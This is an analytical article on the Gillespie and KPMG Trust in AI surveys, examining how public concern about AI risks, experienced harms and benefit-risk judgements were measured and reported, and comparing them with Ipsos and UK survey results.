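# Perceived AI risks and concerns in the Gillespie and KPMG Trust in AI surveys

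## The four surveys and how they measured concern about AI

The Trust in AI surveys are a series of opinion surveys that Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management, has led since 2020 in partnership with KPMG, the international accounting and advisory firm. She began the series at the University of Queensland in Australia and now runs it from Melbourne Business School at the University of Melbourne. Her team asks the public whether they trust AI, how they use it, what benefits they expect and what worries them. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest survey, of 48,340 people in 47 countries. It puts concern about the risks of AI at 79%, though what that figure measures is not immediately clear.

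| Report | Who answered | When they answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 report | People in Australia | 2020 |
| 2021 report | 6,054 people in Australia, Canada, Germany, the UK and the US | 2020 |
| 2023 report | Over 17,000 people in 17 countries | Late 2022 |
| 2025 report | 48,340 people in 47 countries | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 |

Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis (2020) covered only Australia in *Trust In Artificial Intelligence*. The following June, the University of Queensland (2021) announced the study of five Western countries, including Australia. The two studies may share their Australian data, which in both cases dates from 2020. Gillespie and colleagues do not explain in their 2025 account of the programme whether they surveyed Australians twice or used one set of answers in both reports, so it is safer to treat the two as a single measure of Australian opinion.

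*Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by the University of Queensland and KPMG, reports the third survey, which covered the same five countries and 12 more, including China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Its fieldwork ended just before ChatGPT's release, which makes it a useful baseline. The fourth survey covered all 17 of those countries and 30 more. In June 2026, the project page of Gillespie and colleagues at Melbourne Business School still featured the 2025 study, with no mention of a newer wave.

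### KPMG's part in the research

KPMG has supported the work with money and advice. In 2021 Gillespie held the KPMG Chair of Organisational Trust, according to the University of Queensland. A grant attached to that chair and an Australian Government grant to the university helped pay for the 2023 report. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2025 report, partly through a "Chair in Trust" partnership between the university and KPMG.

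Gillespie and colleagues state in the University of Melbourne's record of the study that the university team conducted and reported the research independently. They also sought comments at several stages from an advisory group that included KPMG's global head of AI and the firm's "Global Trusted AI Transformation Leader". Independence here means that the academics controlled the design, analysis and text, while the funder could comment. KPMG sells AI advice and assurance, so a finding that the public is worried and wants outside assurance suits its business. Readers therefore have reason to check the question wording and how answers were counted, which Gillespie and colleagues print beneath their charts.

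### Whose answers make up a global figure

For the 2025 report, the team chose a set of countries that covered every region of the world, included leaders in AI activity, and differed in how responsibly they govern AI, as rated by a published index. Between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country completed the survey online. Because the samples are nearly equal in size, Estonia counts about as much as India in a pooled percentage.

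The published results fit that reading. Gillespie and colleagues follow the International Monetary Fund in classifying 30 of the countries as advanced economies and 17 as emerging ones. They report that 58% of people in advanced economies and 80% in emerging ones use AI regularly. Weighting those two figures by the number of countries gives 66%, which matches the overall share in the report. The "global" figures are averages across 47 countries, 25 of them in Europe, and not estimates for the world's population.

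### One of four applications

Because people may feel differently about an AI that reads cancer scans and one that screens job applicants, the team randomly assigned each respondent to answer questions about one application of AI. The four applications in the 2025 report were generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content on request), healthcare AI, human resources AI, and AI systems in general.

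Respondents first answered questions about themselves and their understanding of AI. They then read a definition of AI, adapted from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's, and a short description of their application. The human resources version, for example, described a system that helps managers choose applicants and predicts which employees will perform well or quit. After reading this material, respondents answered questions about trust, benefits and risks that named the application.

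Random assignment to one of four versions makes the groups comparable. Each group has roughly 12,000 people overall but only about 260 in each country. Even a true random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so national results for a single application are rough.

It also means that the overall 79% combines answers about four things in equal parts. About a quarter of the respondents judged a diagnostic system that doctors use, and another quarter judged a hiring tool. The team chose this mix, and a different set of applications could have produced a different total.

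The mix of AI applications changed between surveys. In 2022, the University of Queensland and KPMG asked about AI in general, healthcare, human resources, public safety and security, and consumer recommender systems, which suggest products or content. They first included generative AI in the 2025 report. Gillespie and colleagues therefore limit their comparison of 2022 with 2024 to the 17 countries and three applications common to both surveys: AI in general, healthcare AI and human resources AI. The headline figures for concern, 73% in the 2023 report and 79% in the 2025 report, cover different countries and applications, so the difference between them does not measure a rise in concern.

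### From likely challenges to concern

The question about risk changed more than the applications did. For the 2021 report, the team asked which AI challenges were likely to affect large numbers of people in the respondent's country within ten years. This question measures what respondents expected, not how worried they were, since someone could calmly rate every challenge as likely or worry about a disaster they thought improbable.

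The question in the 2025 report was "How concerned are you about these potential negative outcomes of AI", followed by the name of the application. It sets no time limit and does not specify whether the harm is to the respondent, the country or people in general. A high percentage on this question is weak evidence of how probable respondents thought the outcome was. The percentages in the 2021 report therefore cannot be combined with those from 2025 to show a trend.

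The 2022 survey's measure of concern is largely comparable to the 2024 survey's. The University of Queensland and KPMG describe the 2022 result as the share of people "concerned about the risks", and Gillespie and colleagues compare the 2022 and 2024 answers on the same five-point scale. The match is not perfect, because the team added or dropped items in some of its measures between the two surveys. For those measures, it recalculated the combined scores from items that had stayed the same or nearly the same.

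Respondents in 2024 saw a list of thirteen negative outcomes, from cybersecurity risks to environmental impact. With a list like this, some people report concern about matters they would never have raised themselves. The team wrote the list after pilot surveys in which people could also describe risks in their own words. Experts commented on the survey as well. The two large pilots had 751 and 793 respondents, all from the UK, the US and Australia, so a worry peculiar to Nigeria or Japan was less likely to be included.

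### Where "concerned" begins

For each outcome, respondents picked one of five answers: "not at all", "to a small extent", "to a moderate extent", "to a large extent" or "to a very large extent". Gillespie and colleagues label the first two "low" and combine the other three as "moderate to high", so a person who is concerned about job loss "to a moderate extent", the midpoint of the scale, counts as concerned.

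Counting moderate concern as concern is defensible, but the resulting percentages suggest stronger concern than the average answer does. In Germany in 2024, 79% were concerned about the three applications compared over time, while the mean answer was 3.4 out of 5, closer to "moderate" (3) than to "large" (4).

How many Germans were strongly concerned? The two published numbers, if they summarise the same set of answers, allow a very wide range. Suppose that all the low answers were "to a small extent" and all the strong ones "to a very large extent". Then a share of about 30% in the top category is enough to produce a mean of 3.4:

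0.21 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 + 0.30 × 5 ≈ 3.4

At the other extreme, nearly all of the 79% could have answered "to a large extent", with most of the low answers at "not at all". The mean would be about the same. So anywhere from three in ten to almost eight in ten answers in Germany could express strong concern. In their main chart of risks, Gillespie and colleagues print only the combined share for each outcome, which does not separate the mildly uneasy from the very worried.

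### What the overall figure averages

The 79% itself invites a misreading. In their summary Gillespie and colleagues write that four in five people are concerned about negative outcomes from AI, which sounds like a count of people: 79 worried, 21 not. The arithmetic points to something else. The shares of respondents concerned about each of the thirteen outcomes were, in descending order, 85, 83, 82, 82, 82, 81, 80, 79, 79, 77, 76, 69 and 68%. They add up to 1,023, and

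1,023 ÷ 13 = 78.7

which rounds to the published 79%. The thirteen shares for experienced harm average 43.2% in the same way, and the published overall figure is 43%. For another set of questions, on whether current regulation is adequate, the chart carries a note that the country results are "amalgamated percentages of all four items". Averaging across items appears to be the team's general practice.

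The overall figure is therefore the average level of concern across the list. On average, respondents were concerned about roughly ten of the thirteen outcomes (0.787 × 13 = 10.2). The figure differs from the share who worried about at least one outcome, which must be at least 85% because that many were concerned about cybersecurity. It also differs from the share who worried about all thirteen, which cannot exceed 68%, the percentage for the outcome that concerned the fewest people.

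This kind of average also depends on which items are on the list. Without the two lowest items, bias and environmental impact, the average would be 81%. Adding two more items that few people worried about would have lowered the average even if nobody's opinion had changed.

### Who the panels missed

The survey company Dynata supplied the respondents from online research panels, which are pools of people who have agreed to take surveys. The team matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, generally to within five percentage points. It removed people who rushed through the questionnaire or failed its attention checks. Professional translators put the survey into each country's main language or languages, and separate translators put it back into English to check for changes in meaning.

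The samples were matched to the population on three traits, but education was not one of them and differed considerably. In emerging economies, the samples tended to have a larger share of university-educated people than the population. In the 2025 report, 87% of Indian respondents had at least an undergraduate degree, as did 82% of Egyptians and 76% of Chinese respondents. The samples in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the population. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and note that they are common in online surveys. Graduates in the survey trust AI more than other respondents do, so the samples from emerging economies probably overstate trust, but it is less clear whether they overstate or understate concern.

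Older people were hard to reach in eight countries: China, Egypt, Greece, Israel, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and Türkiye. On their project page, Gillespie and colleagues call this a "slight under-representation", which understates the gap. People over 65 made up 11% of the sample in Slovenia instead of the expected 27%, 14% instead of 25% in Lithuania, and 16% instead of 27% in Greece.

To test whether these gaps could explain the differences between countries, Gillespie and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a multivariate analysis of covariance, which compares groups after adjusting for other traits, here age and education. The differences they report between countries, and between advanced and emerging economies, remained statistically significant and large enough to matter.

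This is good evidence that the contrasts are not just a by-product of younger or better-educated samples, but weaker evidence that any one country's figure is accurate. Adjusting for education relies on the responses of participants without degrees to estimate the views of everyone without a degree, and India had only about 130 such participants, all from an online panel.

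## How many people reported experiencing harm in 2025

Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether respondents had personally experienced or observed each of the thirteen negative outcomes on their list. Their overall figure is 43%, which they describe as two in five people. The table shows the share who said yes to each outcome and where it ranked among concerns.

| Negative outcome | Experienced or observed | Rank by concern |
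|---|---|---|
| Loss of human interaction and connection | 55% | 2 |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 54% | 10 |
| Misinformation or disinformation | 52% | 3 (tied) |
| Deskilling and dependency | 48% | 3 (tied) |
| System failure | 46% | 8 (tied) |
| Cybersecurity risks | 44% | 1 |
| Job loss | 42% | 7 |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 41% | 3 (tied) |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 40% | 6 |
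| Disadvantage due to unequal access to AI | 40% | 11 |
| Human rights being undermined | 34% | 8 (tied) |
| Environmental impact | 34% | 12 |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 31% | 13 |

Inaccuracy was almost the most commonly reported outcome, though only three others worried fewer people. That makes sense if most of the errors people catch are small, such as a wrong date that the user can correct. Cybersecurity ranked first among people's fears but sixth among their experiences. A serious hack is rarer than a wrong answer and does more damage, so a person can reasonably fear it more without ever having suffered one.

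Bias and environmental impact are at or near the bottom of both rankings. Bias's low position is weak evidence that it is rare, because its victims often cannot see it.

### What the 43% counts

The 43% is an average across the thirteen items, like the overall figure for concern. The share of people who reported at least one harm must be higher, at least 55%, because that many reported the loss of human connection.

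The average also implies that people said yes to about 5.6 of the thirteen outcomes each, but the published figures do not show how evenly those answers were spread. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) write in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, on the research team's website, that 43% had experienced or witnessed "many of these negative outcomes". An average across outcomes cannot support that claim. If everyone had said yes to five or six outcomes, the average could be the same, yet nobody would have reported half the list.

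A larger complication is who got the question. In an endnote, Gillespie and colleagues explain that they put it only to people who said they had experience with the application assigned to them. The endnote hangs from a sentence about benefits, and the chart of harms does not repeat it. The shares with experience were:

- AI systems in general: 59%
- generative AI: 50%
- human resources AI: 21%
- healthcare AI: 18%

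Because the four groups were roughly equal in size, a simple average gives the share of the whole sample that got the question:

(59 + 50 + 21 + 18) ÷ 4 = 37%

That is about 18,000 of the 48,340 respondents. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate for everyone who took the survey:

0.37 × 43% ≈ 16%

On average, each harm on the list was therefore reported by roughly one respondent in six. The estimate for the most common harm, the loss of human connection, is about 20%. The share of all respondents who reported at least one harm is between that figure and 37%, because only 37% were asked the question.

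These estimates assume that the four groups were equal in size and that the published percentages pool everyone who answered. They measure reported harm, which may differ from actual harm. The researchers did not ask the other 63% of respondents, who may also have experienced harm.

The filter also changes which technologies the answers describe. Healthcare and human resources AI account for half of the answers about concern but only about a quarter of the answers about experience (39 of the 148 percentage points above). The remaining answers are about generative AI and AI in general. This shift could explain some of the contrast between the two rankings. Inaccuracy may rank higher among experiences partly because chatbot users make up a larger share of that group.

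### Emerging and advanced economies

Gillespie and colleagues report that the experience of harm was similar in both groups of countries, at 46% in emerging economies and 40% in advanced ones. Among people who had experience with their application, that is a fair description. But far more people in emerging economies had such experience. The endnote gives separate figures for each group of countries, and averaging them in the same way suggests that about 47% of respondents in emerging economies got the question, against 32% in advanced ones. For all respondents, the estimates are then:

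- emerging economies: 0.47 × 46% ≈ 22%
- advanced economies: 0.32 × 40% ≈ 13%

By this calculation, the average harm was about two-thirds more common in emerging economies, mostly because people there were much more likely to have dealt with the application. Among people who had, those in emerging economies were only slightly more likely to report a given harm. The emerging-economy samples contain too many graduates, who use AI more than other people do, so the true gap between the populations may be smaller.

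Gillespie and colleagues highlight a difference between emerging and advanced economies only for job loss. Of those who answered, 46% in emerging economies had experienced or observed it, compared with 34% in advanced economies. By the same method, these figures correspond to about 22% of all respondents in emerging economies and 11% in advanced economies. However, the published figures are not quite consistent. If the endnote is right, people in emerging economies gave about 45% of the answers, so the figure for all countries should be about 39%, not the published 42%. People in emerging economies were probably more likely to report job loss, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

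Results for single countries are even less reliable, because an average advanced economy had only about 330 people who could answer. With that caveat, Latvia had the highest share of people reporting cybersecurity harm, but only five countries were less concerned about it. Portugal was the most concerned but ranked 34th of 47 for experience. If personal experience were the main source of concern, the two rankings should be more similar.

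### Harms or perceptions of harm?

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that these outcomes are "not just 'perceived risks'" but harms that a significant proportion of people are experiencing or observing. This is their strongest claim from the 43% figure, and it goes somewhat further than the survey question supports.

"Experienced or observed" covers both harm to respondents themselves and harm to others. A translator who lost her work to AI and a neighbour who heard about it could both say yes to job loss. Among employees in organisations that use AI, 17% said it had reduced job security, far below the 42% who had experienced or observed job loss. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the 42% had not lost their own jobs. The problem is clearer for environmental impact, because hardly anyone can watch a chatbot's electricity use affect the climate.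 Many of the 34% who said yes were presumably thinking of something they had read.

The question also did not measure severity or frequency. A wrong film recommendation and a wrong cancer diagnosis both count as inaccurate outcomes, and a problem that happened once counts as much as one that happens daily.

People may also misjudge whether AI was responsible for a harm, which can make the figure too high or too low. A worker may blame AI for a redundancy that had other causes, and someone whose bank account is emptied will rarely learn whether the thief used AI.

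Other problems can only lower the figure. Nearly half of all respondents (47%) did not know that social media platforms use AI, although 90% of the sample used these platforms. Someone unaware of this could see many false stories chosen by an algorithm and not think of AI. The filter makes this worse, because a job applicant rejected by software she never knew existed would say she had no experience of human resources AI and would therefore not be asked about harm. A person assigned to healthcare AI also could not report a chatbot's mistake, however serious.

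These data don't show whether the overcounting or the undercounting is larger. The claim is best supported for outcomes that people can recognise themselves, such as a wrong answer or a helpline with no human on it. It is much weaker for bias, manipulation and damage to human rights, which people may report on a guess or experience without knowing it. Even the best-supported items show only that many users have encountered the problem, not how much it harmed them.

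### Reports from work and study

The questions for employees and students are narrower, and some of them avoid these difficulties. Among employees who use AI, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. This question covers only respondents' own mistakes, and they are well placed to know the cause. Their answers are the best evidence in the survey that inaccuracy has practical consequences. The 56% combines about 25% who answered "rarely" and 31% who answered "sometimes" or more often. Among students who use AI, about two-thirds said they had made such mistakes.

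The survey also provides some support for the worry about deskilling. About half of employees (49%) said they at least sometimes relied on AI to do a task instead of learning to do it themselves, and 43% said they at least sometimes felt unable to finish their work without it. This is dependency by most definitions, but it would take a test of skills to determine whether people's skills have declined as a result.

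In a separate set of questions about how AI had affected aspects of work or study, respondents could answer that it had reduced each aspect, increased it or made no difference. The list of thirteen harms did not offer these options. In the table, "worse" and "better" follow Gillespie and colleagues' classification, which counts more surveillance, for example, as worse.

| Effect of AI | Who answered | Worse | Better |
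|---|---|---|---|
| Communication or collaboration | Employees | 19% | 42% |
| Stress and pressure | Employees | 26% | 36% |
| Privacy and compliance risks | Employees | 35% | 19% |
| Monitoring and surveillance | Employees | 42% | 13% |
| Critical thinking | Students | 36% | 37% |
| Communication with teachers and peers | Students | 32% | 30% |
| Trust in students | Students | 34% | 30% |
| Fairness of assessment | Students | 27% | 36% |

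Loss of human connection was the most commonly reported harm in the general part of the survey, where 55% of those who answered had experienced or observed it. The first row shows a different pattern at work, where one in five said AI had reduced communication or collaboration and twice as many said it had increased it. These results can both be true, because the general question gave the disappearance of human customer service as its example, while the workplace question was about colleagues. But the contrast shows that a list of harms alone can mislead readers who take it as a measure of AI's overall effect.

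For both privacy and surveillance, more employees reported that AI had made things worse than reported that it had made them better, and the margin for surveillance was wide. Some monitoring is legitimate, as Gillespie and colleagues point out, so more of it does not always harm the person being watched.

Students were more divided. Roughly a quarter to a third reported each negative effect, and a similar or larger share reported the opposite. Almost equal shares said their critical thinking had got worse and better. This even split offers little reassurance, because the survey covered only 2,499 students across 47 countries and people are poor judges of whether their own thinking has got worse.

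### A British survey that asked everyone

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024, overlapping with the start of Gillespie's fieldwork. It is a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Its design is stronger than Gillespie's in three respects: the sample came from a panel recruited at random, 62% of those invited took part, and every participant saw every question.

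The institutes asked about four online harms "that may have been AI-generated". The most common was false information, which 61% reported, followed by financial fraud or scams (58%), deepfake images or videos (58%) and content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%). Overall, 67% had encountered at least one of the four a few times and 39% had encountered at least one many times.

The two surveys are most comparable on misinformation. Gillespie and colleagues' figure is 52% of those who were asked the question, or an estimated 19% of all their respondents, while the British figure is 61% of all respondents. Much of that threefold difference must come from the method, since the institutes asked everyone and counted harms that only might have involved AI. The whole-sample estimates above are therefore not a reliable measure of the share of the public that AI has harmed. The method also affects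 how countries rank. The UK had one of the three lowest shares reporting cybersecurity harm in the 2025 report, yet most people in the British survey had come across fraud or scams that might have involved AI.

The British question also gives some indication of frequency, which Gillespie's does not, and shows which age groups are most exposed. Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% had encountered deepfakes. Those aged 65 to 74 mentioned fraud most often, at 57%.

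For each of the four harms, at least 20% of respondents were unsure whether what they had encountered was made by AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges this in its account of the results, but its press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), omits the uncertainty and reports that the same 67% had encountered "some form of AI-related harm".

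## How people weighed the risks against the benefits

People can worry about AI and still think it worth having, so Gillespie and colleagues asked a separate question: "For you personally, how do the benefits of AI ... compare to the risks?" The gap held the name of the AI application the respondent was asked about. The seven possible answers ranged from the risks outweighing the benefits to the benefits outweighing the risks, with an even balance in the middle.

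Of the people surveyed, 42% thought the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 32% thought the risks outweigh the benefits, and 26% thought the two were balanced. The published 42% combines people who thought the benefits "slightly outweigh" the risks with people who thought the benefits were far greater. The average of the 47 country means is 4.1 on a scale where 4 is the balance point, a very slight lean towards benefits.

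### Expected and experienced benefits

The team also showed respondents a list of twelve possible benefits, such as less time spent on repetitive tasks, better decisions and greater fairness. On average, 83% expected each benefit at least "to a moderate extent". As with harms, the team asked only people with experience of their application whether they had experienced or observed each benefit. On average, 73% said yes. Increased fairness was the least commonly reported, at 54%.

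As a share of the whole sample, the 73% is roughly 27%, compared with 16% for the average harm. Gillespie and colleagues point out that this lead of benefits over harms fits the benefit-risk judgement. But the list of benefits includes saving time on dull tasks, while the list of harms includes damage to human rights, so the number of "yes" answers is a poor guide to which side matters more.

The average respondent expected about ten of the twelve benefits and was concerned about ten of the thirteen risks. Most people see many of both, and their overall judgment depends on how much weight they give to each.

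### Why countries differ

In Nigeria 74% said the benefits outweighed the risks, in China 69% and in Egypt 61%. Australia had the lowest share, at 30%, just behind New Zealand and the Netherlands at 31%. Advanced economies as a group split almost evenly: 38% chose benefits, 37% risks and 25% a balance, according to the summary on Gillespie and colleagues' website. In emerging economies half chose benefits. If the global figures are simple averages across countries, only about 23% there chose risks:

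(47 × 32 − 30 × 37) ÷ 17 ≈ 23

Concern is practically the same in emerging economies (78%) and advanced ones (79%), so it cannot explain this gap. Expected benefits are a likelier explanation. On average, 90% of people in emerging economies expected each benefit, against 79% in advanced economies. Among those with experience of their application, an average of 82% in emerging economies had seen each benefit, against 65% in advanced economies. The difference was especially large for fairness (66% against 43%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI is worth more where it fills a serious shortage, for example of doctors, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

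However, concern varies within each group, and it seems to matter. The table shows mean ratings of expected benefits and concern on five-point scales, along with the share of people who said the benefits outweighed the risks.

| Country | Expected benefits | Concern | Benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4.1 | 3.2 | 74% |
| China | 3.7 | 3.1 | 69% |
| Egypt | 3.9 | 3.2 | 61% |
| Mexico | 3.9 | 3.7 | 42% |
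| Japan | 3.1 | 3.1 | 41% |
| Colombia | 3.9 | 3.8 | 39% |
| Netherlands | 3.3 | 3.5 | 31% |
| Australia | 2.9 | 3.5 | 30% |

Egyptians and Colombians expected equally large benefits, but Colombians were much more concerned and far less likely to judge that the benefits outweighed the risks. The Japanese expected few benefits and had little concern, and their overall judgement was close to the global average. Across all 47 countries, the mean judgement correlates at about 0.75 with expected benefits and about −0.4 with concern. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) Expected benefits predict a country's judgement better than concern does, but concern also helps predict it.

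The emerging-economy average also depends heavily on eight countries: Nigeria, China, Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa and Türkiye. A majority chose benefits in each of them. In the other nine, all in Latin America or eastern Europe, an average of 42% chose benefits, only four points above the advanced economies. Some of the samples from the first eight countries also overrepresent graduates.

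The share of people who thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits was below 50% in every country. Gillespie and colleagues take this to suggest that most people everywhere acknowledge AI's benefits. That does not follow, because someone can acknowledge large benefits and still think the risks are larger, and someone who sees a balance may think both are trivial.

The 50% test is also easy to pass when a quarter of people choose the middle answer. A majority said the benefits outweigh the risks in only eight countries, and the other 39 had no majority on either side. In 16 countries, all advanced economies, the mean answer was on the risk side of the scale. The conclusion is probably true, but the direct question about expected benefits is better evidence for it.

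### Personal benefits and public risks

The words "for you personally" make the answers hard to interpret, because many of the thirteen risks fall mainly on society, as Gillespie and colleagues note, while many of the benefits go to the person using the tool. An office worker who saves an hour a day with a chatbot, but fears that the same technology will spread lies during the next election, could answer that the benefits outweigh the risks for her and might still give the opposite answer about her country.

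The 42% figure is therefore a poor measure of whether people think AI is good for society. In their executive summary, Gillespie and colleagues drop the qualification and write that 42% believe the benefits outweigh the risks. A question about society could have produced a lower figure because it would also cover harms to other people, though it would cover benefits to them too.

The question about personal risks and benefits hardly made sense for some respondents. More than a quarter of the sample was not working, and some of these people had to judge what a hiring tool meant for them. The middle answer was a natural choice for people with no stake, so the 26% who chose it may include some who were indifferent as well as some who thought the risks and benefits were balanced.

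### Medicine and hiring

In the 2021 report, people thought the benefits outweighed the risks for healthcare AI but not for human resources AI. The 2025 report's chapter on benefits and risks combines the answers across applications, so the closest newer evidence is about trust. In 2024, 52% of people were willing to trust healthcare AI, compared with 42% for human resources AI, 44% for generative AI and 45% for AI in general. Healthcare was the most trusted application in 42 of the 47 countries.

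*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that these also depended on the setting. People tend to support AI that extends what humans can do, as in medical diagnosis. They are more sceptical when it appears to replace human judgement or threaten rights, as in surveillance. The evidence comes disproportionately from rich countries. Of the studies reviewed, 28% covered the United States and only about 10% compared several countries.

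That distinction only partly fits hiring. In the survey's descriptions, doctors and managers both use AI to inform decisions they make themselves. Whose interests the tool serves may be the more important difference. A patient and a doctor both want the right diagnosis, whereas an employer can be pleased with software that rejects a good applicant. Asking about benefits "for you personally" would reveal that difference.

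Among people with experience of AI in healthcare or human resources, 62% to 64% had seen it increase fairness, compared with 41% to 42% for generative AI and AI in general. But the minority with experience of human resources AI may include many managers who chose the software and few applicants who were rejected by it.

### The fall between 2022 and 2024

In the 17 countries that took part in both surveys, the share who said benefits outweighed risks fell from 50% to 41%, and the mean answer from 4.4 to 4.1. Gillespie and colleagues found a decline in 15 countries and no change in the means for Estonia and Korea. The largest falls were in Brazil, from 71% to 44%, and India, from 72% to 55%.

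Expected benefits stayed the same in most countries between 2022 and 2024. Mean concern rose from 3.3 to 3.4, but rounding understates the increase. The 17 country means for concern average 3.26 in 2022 and 3.44 in 2024, a rise of almost 0.2, or about 5% of the length of the five-point scale. That is nearly as large as the fall in people's judgement of benefits against risks, which was about 6% of the length of its seven-point scale.

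In individual countries, changes in concern matched poorly with changes in the judgement that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. In Singapore, mean concern did not change, but the judgement fell from 4.7 to 4.3. Germany had one of the largest increases in concern but only an average fall in the judgement. In China, people became slightly less concerned and also slightly less convinced that the benefits outweighed the risks.

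The cut-off partly explains why the percentages fell so sharply. Brazil's and India's means both fell by about 0.6, but the share choosing benefits fell by 27 points in Brazil and 17 in India, presumably because more Brazilians had been just above the cut-off. But the cut-off cannot explain the whole decline. If nine people in every hundred had moved from "slightly outweigh" to a balance and nobody else had changed, the mean would have fallen by only 0.09. It fell by about 0.3, so answers must have shifted elsewhere on the scale too.

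Gillespie and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people are moving from hype to a more realistic view as they use AI and discover its limits. This fits the fall in perceived trustworthiness from 63% to 56%, but it fits less well with expected benefits, which should also have dropped if experience had disappointed people.

The differences between countries don't support the idea that experience with AI lowered people's judgements either. Employees' use of AI at work rose by 29 percentage points in the US and 23 in the UK, where the mean judgement fell by 0.3 and 0.2. In Brazil and India, use rose by only 8 and 7 points, and the judgement fell by 0.6. Across the 17 countries, the two changes are practically unrelated, although this is a rough test because use at work was already high in Brazil and India. The team also surveyed different people each time, so it could not observe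 whether anyone's opinion changed with experience.

People may also have been judging different kinds of AI at the two dates. In late 2022, before ChatGPT, "AI systems" may have brought to mind recommendation software or robots, while two years later many people would have thought of chatbots. If so, the fall should be larger for AI in general than for healthcare AI, because the description of healthcare AI names a specific medical use.

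The change could also be in something the list of risks didn't measure. Someone may be as concerned about job loss as before but give it more weight against the benefits. The trend in concern also excludes any worry that was on the list of risks in only one of the two surveys.

### The Ipsos surveys found a rise

The market research company Ipsos runs an annual AI Monitor, which asks whether people agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Its results moved in the opposite direction. Agreement across 26 countries rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, with increases in 18 of them, according to *Ipsos longitudinal data* (2026), a research log that cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. Agreement reached 59% in 2025, according to *Public Opinion*, a chapter of the newer index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index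 Report 2026* (2026) notes that the increases were widespread but not universal.

The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with a favourable statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. "Drawbacks" also sounds milder than "risks", and "products and services" suggests things people choose to use rather than software that screens their job applications. The countries surveyed also differ. Because a similar question produced a rise, the fall from 50% to 41% may not reflect a general turn against AI.

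The two series mostly agree on geography. In the 2024 Ipsos results, China was highest at 83% and the Netherlands lowest at 36%. Latin America is an exception. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a summary of the latest Monitor, says people there are more likely than average to see more benefits than drawbacks, while most of the Latin American countries in the 2025 report are close to its overall 42%. People in these countries expect large benefits but are also very concerned, so they may answer less favourably when asked about "risks" than about "drawbacks".

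Ipsos also reports that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the arrival of ChatGPT. Gillespie and colleagues had only two surveys, so they could not tell whether the decline they found was sudden or gradual. If it happened at the same time as the shift Ipsos found, a reaction to the news explains it better than two years of learning from experience.

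### What predicts trust and acceptance

Gillespie and colleagues also examined how concern and expected benefits relate to trust in AI and acceptance of its use. They used a structural equation model, which combines answers to related questions into underlying attitudes and estimates all the links between those attitudes at once. In this model, four attitudes predict trust, and the same four, together with trust, predict acceptance. Concern and expected benefits are two of the four, and the benefit-risk judgement is not included.

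| Predictor | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Acceptance, including the route through trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and confidence in institutions | .62 | .17 | .44 |
| Expected benefits | .23 | .22 | .32 |
| AI literacy | .11 | .12 | .17 |
| Perceived risks | −.08 | −.05 | −.08 |

The last column adds the indirect effect through trust to the direct effect on acceptance, using the model's coefficient of .43 between trust and acceptance. For perceived risks, the total is −.05 + (−.08 × .43) ≈ −.08.

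These coefficients are standardized, so they are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread around the average. A coefficient of −.08 means that if two people have the same AI literacy, expected benefits and view of institutions, but one is a standard deviation more concerned about risks, the model predicts that person's trust to be 0.08 standard deviations lower. If the standard deviation of trust were 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, this would be a very small difference of about 0.12 points.

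Gillespie and colleagues call the predictors "drivers" and write of their "influence" and "impact", but in the appendix they warn that "causality between concepts cannot and should not be inferred", because everyone answered once and reported their own attitudes. The warning is more accurate than the causal wording, since trust in AI could lead people to assume that its safeguards are adequate, or a generally favourable feeling could raise both trust and confidence in the safeguards.

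There is good reason to suspect this of the largest coefficient, .62. In a separate question, 83% said they were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet an average of 43% agreed with statements that current regulation and safeguards were adequate. At least 26% of the sample must therefore have approved of current rules without knowing of any. One of the statements was that there were enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with AI, which is close to a question about trust, so some of the .62 probably comes from overlap between the questions.

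Perceived risks may matter more than their small coefficient suggests, because it leaves out any effect that works through the other attitudes. For example, a frightening story about AI might reduce someone's trust by convincing her that the law is too weak, but that effect would fall under safeguards in the model.

Concern is also high nearly everywhere, and a model of this kind can only explain differences between people. If everyone were equally concerned, concern could lower trust across the whole population without having a measurable coefficient. Concern may have more to do with what people want from governments than with trust or acceptance. Seventy percent said that AI needs regulation.
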